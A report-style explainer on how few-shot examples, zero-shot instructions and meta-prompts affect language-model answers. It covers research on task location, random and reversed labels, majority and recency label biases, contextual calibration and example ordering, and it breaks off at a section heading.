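# Few-shot examples versus zero-shot meta-prompts: how examples in a prompt bias language-model reasoning, and how the alternatives compare

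## What are few-shot examples, zero-shot prompts and meta-prompts?

Few-shot and zero-shot prompting are two ways to give a task to a large language model, a program that continues the text it receives. A few-shot prompt places a small number of solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt gives an instruction or template without examples. A meta-prompt is a general instruction or template, usually without examples, that the model turns into a procedure for the particular problem. Researchers have compared these methods since 2020, partly to find out which produces more correct answers and partly because examples can bias a model's answers in unintended ways.

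### How a prompt affects the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and the model computes again. The prompt is all the text that the model receives at the start. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

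P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The whole prompt x appears in every factor, so the question, the examples, their order and even a stray line break may each change the probabilities. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that these probabilities cover the ways *any* writer might continue the text, including ways the user never had in mind. In their example, the prompt was an instruction to translate French to English, followed by a French sentence. The most common failure was to reply with another French sentence, because nothing in the prompt ruled out a longer French passage.

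In-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour that comes from its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses the term without deciding whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,565 papers, calls the word "learn" misleading for this reason.

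### One problem, five prompts

If three pens cost £2, how much do twelve cost? Twelve pens make four groups of three, so the answer is £8. The table shows five ways to give this problem to a model.

| Kind of prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? Answer: |
| Few-shot | Two apples cost £1. What do ten apples cost? Answer: £5. Four stamps cost £3. What do eight stamps cost? Answer: £6. Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? Answer: |
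| Few-shot with chains of thought | Two apples cost £1. What do ten apples cost? Answer: Ten apples are five groups of two. Each group costs £1, and 5 × £1 = £5. The answer is £5. Four stamps cost £3. What do eight stamps cost? Answer: Eight stamps are two groups of four. Each group costs £3, and 2 × £3 = £6. The answer is £6. Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? Answer: |
| Zero-shot "think step by step" | Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? Answer: Let's think step by step. |
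| Meta-prompt | Problem: Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? Before answering, (1) name the kind of problem this is; (2) list the quantities given and the quantity wanted; (3) choose a method that fits and carry it out in steps; (4) check the result against the question; (5) write the final answer on a line of its own. |

Researchers call a solved example in a prompt an exemplar or a demonstration. "K-shot" means k exemplars, so the few-shot prompts above are 2-shot. The exemplars about apples and stamps show that the reply should be an amount in pounds, but they add no information about pens. In the plain few-shot version, they also lead the model to answer without working, because they show none themselves.

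A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by adding the working to each exemplar. They wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. To find out why, they had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it did about as well as with ordinary few-shot prompting. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer, as expected from the formula above, because text that follows an answer cannot change that answer's probability.

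The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (weights). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than they did without them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had similarly found, in the earlier paper *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, that the models of that time lost accuracy on competition mathematics when they wrote out a solution before answering.

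Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars and put "Let's think step by step" after every question, whatever the task. Because there were no exemplars to set the form of the answer, they had to run the model twice. The first run produced the reasoning. For the second, they appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and let the model complete it.

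The five numbered steps of the meta-prompt contain nothing about pens or prices, so the model has to identify the problem as one of proportion and choose a method. The difference between a meta-prompt and "think step by step" is small, though. One of the meta-prompts that Reynolds and McDonell published in 2021 reads "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and by that standard Kojima and colleagues' "think step by step" sentence is a short meta-prompt too.

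### How few-shot prompting became standard

Before 2020 the usual way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the task, thousands of them or more, and so changing its weights. Brown and colleagues, at OpenAI, saw two main drawbacks. Somebody had to collect a new dataset for every task, and a large model trained on a narrow dataset could latch on to accidental regularities in it. Their alternative was GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, whose weights they left alone. They tested it few-shot, with as many exemplars as would fit into its window of 2,048 tokens (typically 10 to 100), then one-shot, and then zero-shot with only an instruction. Some of the scores, in per cent correct:

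| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

Exemplars nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions but barely changed it on HellaSwag. In LAMBADA, the most instructive row, the right completion is always a single word, but nothing in ordinary text continuation imposes that limit, so a model gives some probability to longer endings. Several fill-in-the-blank exemplars made the one-word rule clear. One exemplar was worse than none, perhaps because, as Brown and colleagues suggest, a model needs several to recognise the pattern. Across 42 benchmarks combined, few-shot accuracy also rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did.

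These results made few-shot prompting the usual method. Kojima and colleagues remarked in 2022 that researchers took it for granted on hard reasoning tasks, to the point that Wei and colleagues had not reported zero-shot scores.

The critics' first complaints were practical. A person has to write suitable exemplars for each task, and Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the exemplars posed a different type of question from the one being tested. Accuracy could also depend on details as trivial as the exemplars' order. Wei and colleagues had a partial answer. Three of them independently wrote chains of thought for the same exemplars, and although the scores differed, every version beat ordinary few-shot prompting by a wide margin.

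Reynolds and McDonell argued, based partly on a small translation test with GPT-3, that exemplars mostly identify a task the model already knows rather than teach it, a hypothesis known as task location. If so, well-chosen words might identify the task just as well, without the risk that an exemplar's content leaks into the answer. They called finding such words prompt programming, which means designing natural-language prompts that make the intended behaviour the likely continuation.

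Brown and colleagues acknowledged that zero-shot prompting might avoid spurious correlations, except those common throughout the training text. They also thought it "unfairly hard" in some cases. For instance, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash doesn't specify what the table should contain, which one example would make clear. Practice has since moved partly towards the critics' view. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes examples with written-out reasoning as a technique later replaced by explicit requests for reasoning steps.

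### Four things called a meta-prompt

The literature uses "meta-prompt" in at least four senses. For Reynolds and McDonell, it is a seed, sometimes only a phrase such as "This problem asks us to", that expands into a specific prompt or procedure when the model combines it with a question. *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2023) defines it as a structured template without examples that sets the form of the reasoning and output for a whole family of tasks. In *Meta-Prompting* (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024), it is the standing instruction to a coordinating model, which splits up a problem and writes fresh instructions for further calls to the same model, each assigned an expert role. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), it is the text given to a model used to find better prompts, and it contains earlier prompts with their scores and several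 exemplars.

A meta-prompt in the optimiser's sense can therefore contain examples, and a claim that "meta-prompting" beats few-shot prompting means little unless we know which kind of meta-prompt was tested. *MO-CAPO* (2026) still uses the optimiser's sense, applying the word to a template that asks a model to merge two prompts into one. In this report, "meta-prompt" without qualification means a task-general instruction or template that the model turns into a procedure or prompt for a specific problem. Automatic searches for better prompts include instruction optimisation, which looks for the best instruction text, and exemplar optimisation, which looks for the best set of exemplars. Both score the candidates on labelled data.

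### The benchmarks

Five sets of questions recur in the experiments.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
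- BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 varied tasks on which, when its compilers chose them, no language model beat the average human rater; *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts 6,511 questions in it.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine.

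AIME and GPQA matter mostly for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, points out that eight of the older benchmark's 23 tasks offer only two possible answers. This is a weakness for any study of bias, because guessing already scores well on such tasks and a preference for one answer can shift the result.

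### Three kinds of bias and two comparisons

"Bias" has three meanings in this literature. One is label bias, a tendency to favour certain answers regardless of the question. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a prompt with ten examples from one class and two from another, which may make the model favour the larger class.

A prompt can also bias how a model reasons. Suppose the exemplars for the pens problem had all first worked out the price of a single item, rounded to the nearest penny. This method gives the right answer for apples at two for £1. A model that copied it for the pens would get 67p each and a wrong total of £8.04 for twelve, even though every exemplar was correct.

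The third meaning is social stereotyping, where a model's output depends on a person's sex, race, religion or similar traits when it should not. The training text is an obvious source of this, and leaving examples out of the prompt does not remove it.

Prompts should be compared separately on accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and on freedom from unwanted influence, because prompts with the same accuracy can differ in how they influence the answers. Suppose two prompts each produce 80 correct replies to 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. The model makes ten mistakes in each direction with the first prompt, but all 20 of its mistakes with the second are a wrong "yes", which shows a strong lean towards that answer. To detect such an influence, an experimenter has to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the exemplars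 or the proportion of each label among them, and check whether the answers change.

The same test applies to prompts without exemplars. Zhang and colleagues claim that their templates prevent direct leakage from exemplars and reduce sensitivity to which ones are chosen. They do not claim that this makes an evaluation unbiased, because the results can still depend on the template's wording, the model's training data, the settings for picking tokens and the evaluator.

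## Do examples teach a task, or point to one the model already knows?

If the task-location hypothesis is right, a well-worded prompt should work almost as well without exemplars. But better wording may not make up for leaving them out if they teach the model something it did not know. Researchers have tested this by removing the exemplars, giving them random or reversed answers, and adding hundreds of them.

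### A translation test on GPT-3

Reynolds and McDonell tried the idea on French-to-English translation, with two sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered under the names Babbage and Curie. They scored the output with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the shares of the machine's single words, word pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the human version. Then

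BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is 1 unless the machine's text is shorter than the human's, in which case it is smaller. A good translation in different words can score well below 100. A reply in French scores close to zero even if the model could have translated the sentence, so a low score may mean either poor translation or a failure to recognise the request.

Their simplest template was "French:" followed by the sentence, then "English:" on the next line. In another, a "masterful French translator" was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. They also reran OpenAI's prompt, with at most ten examples because the service did not allow the original 64.

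| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: / English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the template with no examples beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt by more than five points, and adding ten examples to the template gained only 0.1. Reynolds and McDonell argued that a few sentence pairs cannot teach a language's vocabulary and grammar, so the model must already have both in its weights.

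Results from Brown and colleagues for the full-sized GPT-3 fit this argument. Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised its translation score by 18.0 points for French into English (21.2 to 39.2) but by only 7.4 for English into French (25.2 to 32.6). A sentence pair contains the same information in both directions, so the difference probably comes from how well the model already wrote each language, since 93% of the words in its training text were English.

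Adding a single example lowered the bare template's score by 5.7 points on Curie and 5.5 on Babbage. After reading the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell attributed this to "semantic contamination", in which the model treated the example and the new sentence as one continuous text, and content from the example appeared in the answer. For instance, if the example is about a ship's captain and the next sentence is "Il est parti" ("He has left"), the model might write "The captain has left." Ten examples on unrelated subjects make it clearer that the pairs are independent. But the effect depends on the prompt, since one example improved the results of OpenAI's own prompt on both models.

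The experiment shows that better wording recovered much of what examples had added on one task. Reynolds and McDonell drew a broader conclusion, but nobody had shown that 64 examples would add nothing to a good template. On Babbage, the bare template without examples scored lower than OpenAI's prompt with ten, although the "masterful translator" prompt beat both. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples were higher than any in the table, at 36.4 for a model of 6.7 billion parameters and 38.3 for one of 13 billion. Reynolds and McDonell assumed that Babbage and Curie were these two models, but Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, put them at about 1.3 and 6.7 billion. Curie's best score is still three points below that of the smaller OpenAI model. The rerun one-example scores were also well below the published ones, so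 the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

### Task location as Bayesian inference

Task location can be written as a formula. Let D be the examples in the prompt, x the new question, y an answer and t any task the model might take itself to be doing. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) × p(t | D)

The factor p(y | x, t) is the probability that the model answers x with y when it is doing task t. It comes from training, and the examples do not change it. They change only p(t | D), the probability of each task given the examples D. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(t) × p(D | t), the task's probability before the examples times the probability of those examples under that task.

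Suppose a prompt contains a French sentence, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to "translate" and 0.8 to "carry on in French". Each example is six times as likely if the task is translation, so it multiplies the odds on translation by six. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One example raises them to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. A second raises the odds to 9 and the probability to 0.9, and a third raises the probability to 0.98. If the model gets 80% of sentences right when it translates and none when it carries on in French, its accuracy is 16% with no examples, 48% with one, 72% with two and 79% with three. The model's skill at translation is 80% throughout, although a graph of its accuracy would look like learning. An instruction that raised the starting probability to 0.9 would help as much as the first two examples, which is how this account explains the success of a bare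 template.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for simplified training text. Each document follows one hidden "concept", a set of rules for which token tends to come after which, and a model has to infer the concept to predict the text well. But a few-shot prompt doesn't look like a normal document. A biography might give a name, a nationality and then an occupation, whereas a few-shot prompt might give a name, a nationality and then another name. They showed that the model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than is obscured by the unnatural transitions between examples.

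The proof assumes that the right concept was among those in the training text. In the formula, a task that starts at zero probability stays there however many examples follow. Xie and colleagues checked this with small models trained on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed on prompts from five new concepts. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. They attributed the drop to the distracting structure of the prompt, which could also explain the one-example drop in the translation test, whether or not content leaked.

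Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also proved that a model can efficiently pick up a task from examples, and found that it does so more by identifying the task than by learning it. They too assumed that the training text is a mixture of tasks, so neither proof shows whether a real model ever learns a task outside that mixture.

Real models follow Bayes' rule only approximately. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires the prediction made before the next example to equal the average prediction made after it, taken over what that example might be. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, nevertheless fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama-3.1-8B as it answered yes-or-no questions after examples in the style of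 a given personality. The formula predicts that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting. In the translation case above, each example adds the same amount, log 6, to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues had to let the total grow more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples count for less than earlier ones.

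### Random answers

If examples only identify the task, it should matter little whether their answers are right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on classification and multiple-choice questions from 26 datasets (the two largest models on six of them). They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced each correct answer with one picked at random from the possible answers, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". This lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Examples with random answers were still mostly much better than no examples.

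Min and colleagues then tested what the examples did contribute. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences from another source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the prompt contained only the questions or only the labels, the model did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The examples therefore helped by showing the kind of text to expect, the allowed answers and the layout. Min and colleagues agreed with Reynolds and McDonell that examples locate a task, but disagreed that this makes examples unnecessary. They thought examples were the easiest and least ambiguous way to convey a task.

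Some losses were much larger than the averages suggest. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, dropped by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news. Across classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points when every label was wrong. Random labels are also a weak test of learning. In a two-class task, about half of them are right by chance, so the examples offer no consistent rule for the model to follow in place of the usual one.

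### Reversed and meaningless labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples, so that good reviews became "negative" and bad ones "positive". They gave 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score close to zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions), never fell clearly below chance.

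They also tried "foo" and "bar" as labels. These words have no relevant meaning, so the model must work out the rule from the pairs. Performance fell a lot in small models but little in large ones. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, did better than PaLM with these labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning made the model better at learning new labels but less able to follow examples that reversed familiar ones.

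Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning on the same 16 datasets. They tested recognition with random labels, because a model can then do well only by identifying the task and using what it already knows. To test task learning, they replaced each label with an arbitrary number and left the task description out of the prompt. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters showed recognition, scoring about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Recognition did not improve with model size or more examples, but task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with numbers as with the ordinary labels. The same model could not follow reversed labels in the test by Jerry Wei and colleagues. It seems easier for a model to learn a new name for a familiar category than to use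 the familiar name for its opposite.

Whether this counts as learning a task depends on the definition. Pan and colleagues conceded that a model might be linking the examples back to concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. A model that correctly labels good reviews "1" could already tell good reviews from bad, and the examples taught it only which label to use. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a known task and to learn a new one compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

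Recent results cast doubt on the claim that small models cannot follow reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, defended the claim after testing eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples. The main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so even a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score zero. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B gave the reversed label 52.6% of the time after eight reversed examples, and the true one 47.4%. On sentiment tasks, one reversed example lowered its accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model was still moving towards the new rule at the largest number of examples tested. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*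 (2025) reports that every model it tested, including two with about 1.2 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

Training still has a lasting effect. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared normal and reversed labels at the largest number of examples used for each model and task. The models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. In the Bayesian account, a strong starting belief would slow a model's learning of the reversed labels but would not stop it.

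Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a result in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that is harder to explain by task location. They put an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis beside each of 32 examples, so the task was clear. They then edited the examples but kept the labels correct. For example, they changed a sentence beginning "I can say", labeled "positive", to one beginning "I can't say", labeled "negative". With all 32 edited, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy only slightly. The model evidently picked up more from the examples than which task to do, perhaps a habit of reversing the apparent sentiment. The largest models in the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 families were almost unaffected.

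### Hundreds of examples and unfamiliar tasks

Later models accept much longer prompts than GPT-3 did, in some cases 128,000 tokens or more, which is enough for hundreds or thousands of examples. Researchers call prompting with that many examples many-shot learning. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2024), among others, with finding that it brings substantial gains over few-shot prompts on various tasks.

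Bigelow and colleagues used one of Agarwal's tests, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" exchange meanings on sentences from financial news. Llama-3.1-8B learned the new meanings, but it needed substantially more examples than it did for the personality questions. The same model was evenly split after eight reversed examples in Krishna Kumar's experiment. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that having too few examples was part of the problem there. Krishna Kumar cites Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that smaller models struggle to override familiar labels even with hundreds of examples, so model size probably matters as well.

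More examples do not always help. *AdapShot* (2026) tested prompts with up to 1,024 examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% with 256 examples and 73% with 512. In *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023), a model with only 350 million parameters did best with a single example on six of ten datasets.

The type of task matters too. In *AdapShot*, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached about 65% on OpenBookQA but only 23% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, even with 1,024 examples. Examples can make it clear that the reply should be a short fact, but the answer to one trivia question rarely helps with another, so the model still has to know each fact.

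Tables of data are a better test of learning from examples, because the rule is in the examples and the model is unlikely to know it beforehand. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) gave the same examples to a Qwen language model and to a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. The first dataset below, "splice", involves classifying DNA sequences. Scores range from 0 to 1.

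| Dataset and number of examples | Random forest | Qwen | Qwen after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| splice, 8 | 0.461 | 0.411 | 0.467 |
| splice, 512 | 0.906 | 0.487 | 0.530 |
| sylvine, 8 | 0.599 | 0.607 | 0.557 |
| sylvine, 512 | 0.907 | 0.599 | 0.840 |

The forest's results prove that 512 examples contained enough information to find most of the rule, yet Qwen gained little on splice and nothing on sylvine. The last column is for a version trained further to learn from many examples in its prompt. It came close to the forest on sylvine but remained far behind on splice. So how much a model can learn from a prompt depends partly on what its training prepared it to learn. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that no method can work on every possible task, so a new task must have something in common with those in training. *How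 Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates the error of choosing the wrong task, which is the only one task location concerns, from the error of performing badly on a new task.

*CL-bench* (2026) distinguishes showing a pattern through examples from supplying new knowledge as text, which the model then has to apply with reasoning abilities it already has. A prompt could supply the missing trivia facts as text.

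There is still no agreed theory of how examples work. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as activating the right part of a model's existing knowledge, while the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls in-context learning "poorly understood". The experiments suggest that the role of examples depends on the task. For translation, ordinary sentiment analysis and trivia, a few examples mostly identify the task and the form of the answer, because the model needs far more knowledge than they contain. Examples can also teach the model a new way to use what it already knows, such as labelling with numbers or swapping familiar labels. This works better with larger models and, up to a point, more examples. Even hundreds of examples may not be enough to teach a rule as unfamiliar as the one in splice.

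This affects what a prompt loses when it has no examples. A person can state many conventions, such as "call good reviews negative", in one sentence, and a model that follows instructions well may not need examples of them. Examples are probably hardest to replace when people can recognise the right answer but cannot explain the rule behind it.

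## How do examples push a model towards particular answers?

Examples can help a model and still pull its answers towards particular labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this pull in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. One of their tests used SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". They put four labelled sentences in each prompt and tried every order. For a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, reordering the same four examples moved accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time. With two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

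The Bayesian account of task location does not predict this sensitivity to order. If the examples are independent, their probability under a task is the product of their separate probabilities, which is the same in any order, so a model that followed Bayes' rule would treat all orders alike.

### Three biases in GPT-3

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues varied the mix and order of the labels and counted how often the model answered "Positive". Half of the test reviews were positive, so an unbiased model would give that answer about half the time.

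When one label was more common in the prompt, the model predicted it far too often. This majority-label bias also explains why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, where the model sorts short descriptions into 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the only label in its prompt.

Recency bias is the tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". Recency could outweigh the more common answer in the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the model's answers were "Negative".

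Both biases also appeared when the model had to supply a fact, such as a person's place of birth. With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its predictions repeated one of the four answers, whereas the right answer was among them only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the answers from the first and second examples by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those from the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1. (These add up to more than the overall excess, presumably because the same answer can occur in several examples.)

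Common-token bias comes from the model's training text rather than the examples. The model favours words that were frequent in that text, so it may answer "America" when the right answer is a rarer name. On DBPedia, GPT-3 chose the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common in the test. The prompts contained no examples, so removing examples cannot eliminate this bias. Across all 14 labels, the correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

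Leaning towards the majority label can be reasonable. If somebody picked the examples at random, three positives out of four are weak evidence that most reviews are positive. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each label to the count, estimates the share of positives as (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. That could justify answering "Positive" when a review is ambiguous, but not answering "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts can have the same problem, such as when option A is the correct answer in every example.

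### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shifted the probabilities without destroying the information in them. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave nearly all reviews a high probability of being positive, but the probability was higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. Raising the threshold for answering "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made the model right 94% of the time.

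Finding that threshold directly takes labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates it without any, by keeping the whole prompt but replacing the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label the same probability. Let C be the prompt with its examples, x the real input, y a label and p₀(y) the probability of y after "N/A". The calibrated score is

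q(y) = [p(y | x, C) / p₀(y)] ÷ Σₖ [p(k | x, C) / p₀(k)]

where the sum runs over all the labels k. The method picks the label with the highest score.

With one of their two-example prompts, the model gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of "Positive" and 38.2% of "Negative". Suppose it gives a real review 58% and 42%, so the uncalibrated answer is "Positive". Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A", which gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative". Scaled to add up to one, these are 46% and 54%, so the answer changes to "Negative". The probability of "Positive" was lower for the review than for "N/A", so the review is evidence against that label. When there are only two labels, the division has the same effect as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

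Bayes' rule shows what the division assumes. If p₀(y) is a good estimate of p(y | C), the label's probability before the model sees any input, then

p(y | x, C) / p(y | C) = p(x | y, C) / p(x | C)

The last denominator is the same for every label, so the method picks the label that makes the review most probable, regardless of how common that label is. This is sensible if the labels are equally common, but it discards useful information if nine reviews in ten really are positive.

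The gains were often large. These are average accuracies over five random sets of examples, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-3 model | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 |
| AG News (4 news topics) | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 4 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Fact retrieval | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

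Calibration added little where the model already did well, and nothing to fact retrieval once the prompt contained four examples. Its effect also depended on the content-free input. In a one-example test on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three such inputs for their main results.

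### Why is one order better than another?

Recency doesn't fully explain the effect of example order, because the label patterns that work well differ between models. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples, two positive and two negative, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. The ranking of the orders on a smaller GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ranking on the largest. The rankings of the six possible patterns of positive and negative labels were just as inconsistent. Recency can therefore explain why a particular order fails on one model, but it can't be used to choose a good order for another.

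Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt, but only on some tests. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy between prompts was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 points for the 175-billion-parameter version. On Subj, which tests whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the larger model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. In GPT-2, adding more examples raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation between prompts.

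Most of the bad orders had something in common, which was that the model gave almost everything the same label. Contextual calibration raised accuracy considerably, but the results still varied a lot from one order to another. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for orders that produce a balanced set of answers. They had the model generate new inputs by continuing the prompts, threw away the labels it generated with them, and then had it label all these inputs under each order. If p(v) is the share of inputs that receive label v, the entropy of an order is

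H = −Σᵥ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1, while a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47. Choosing example orders with high entropy raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the best orders chosen in hindsight. The method needs no labelled data beyond the examples, but like contextual calibration, it works best when the true labels are fairly balanced.

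### Better baselines than "N/A"

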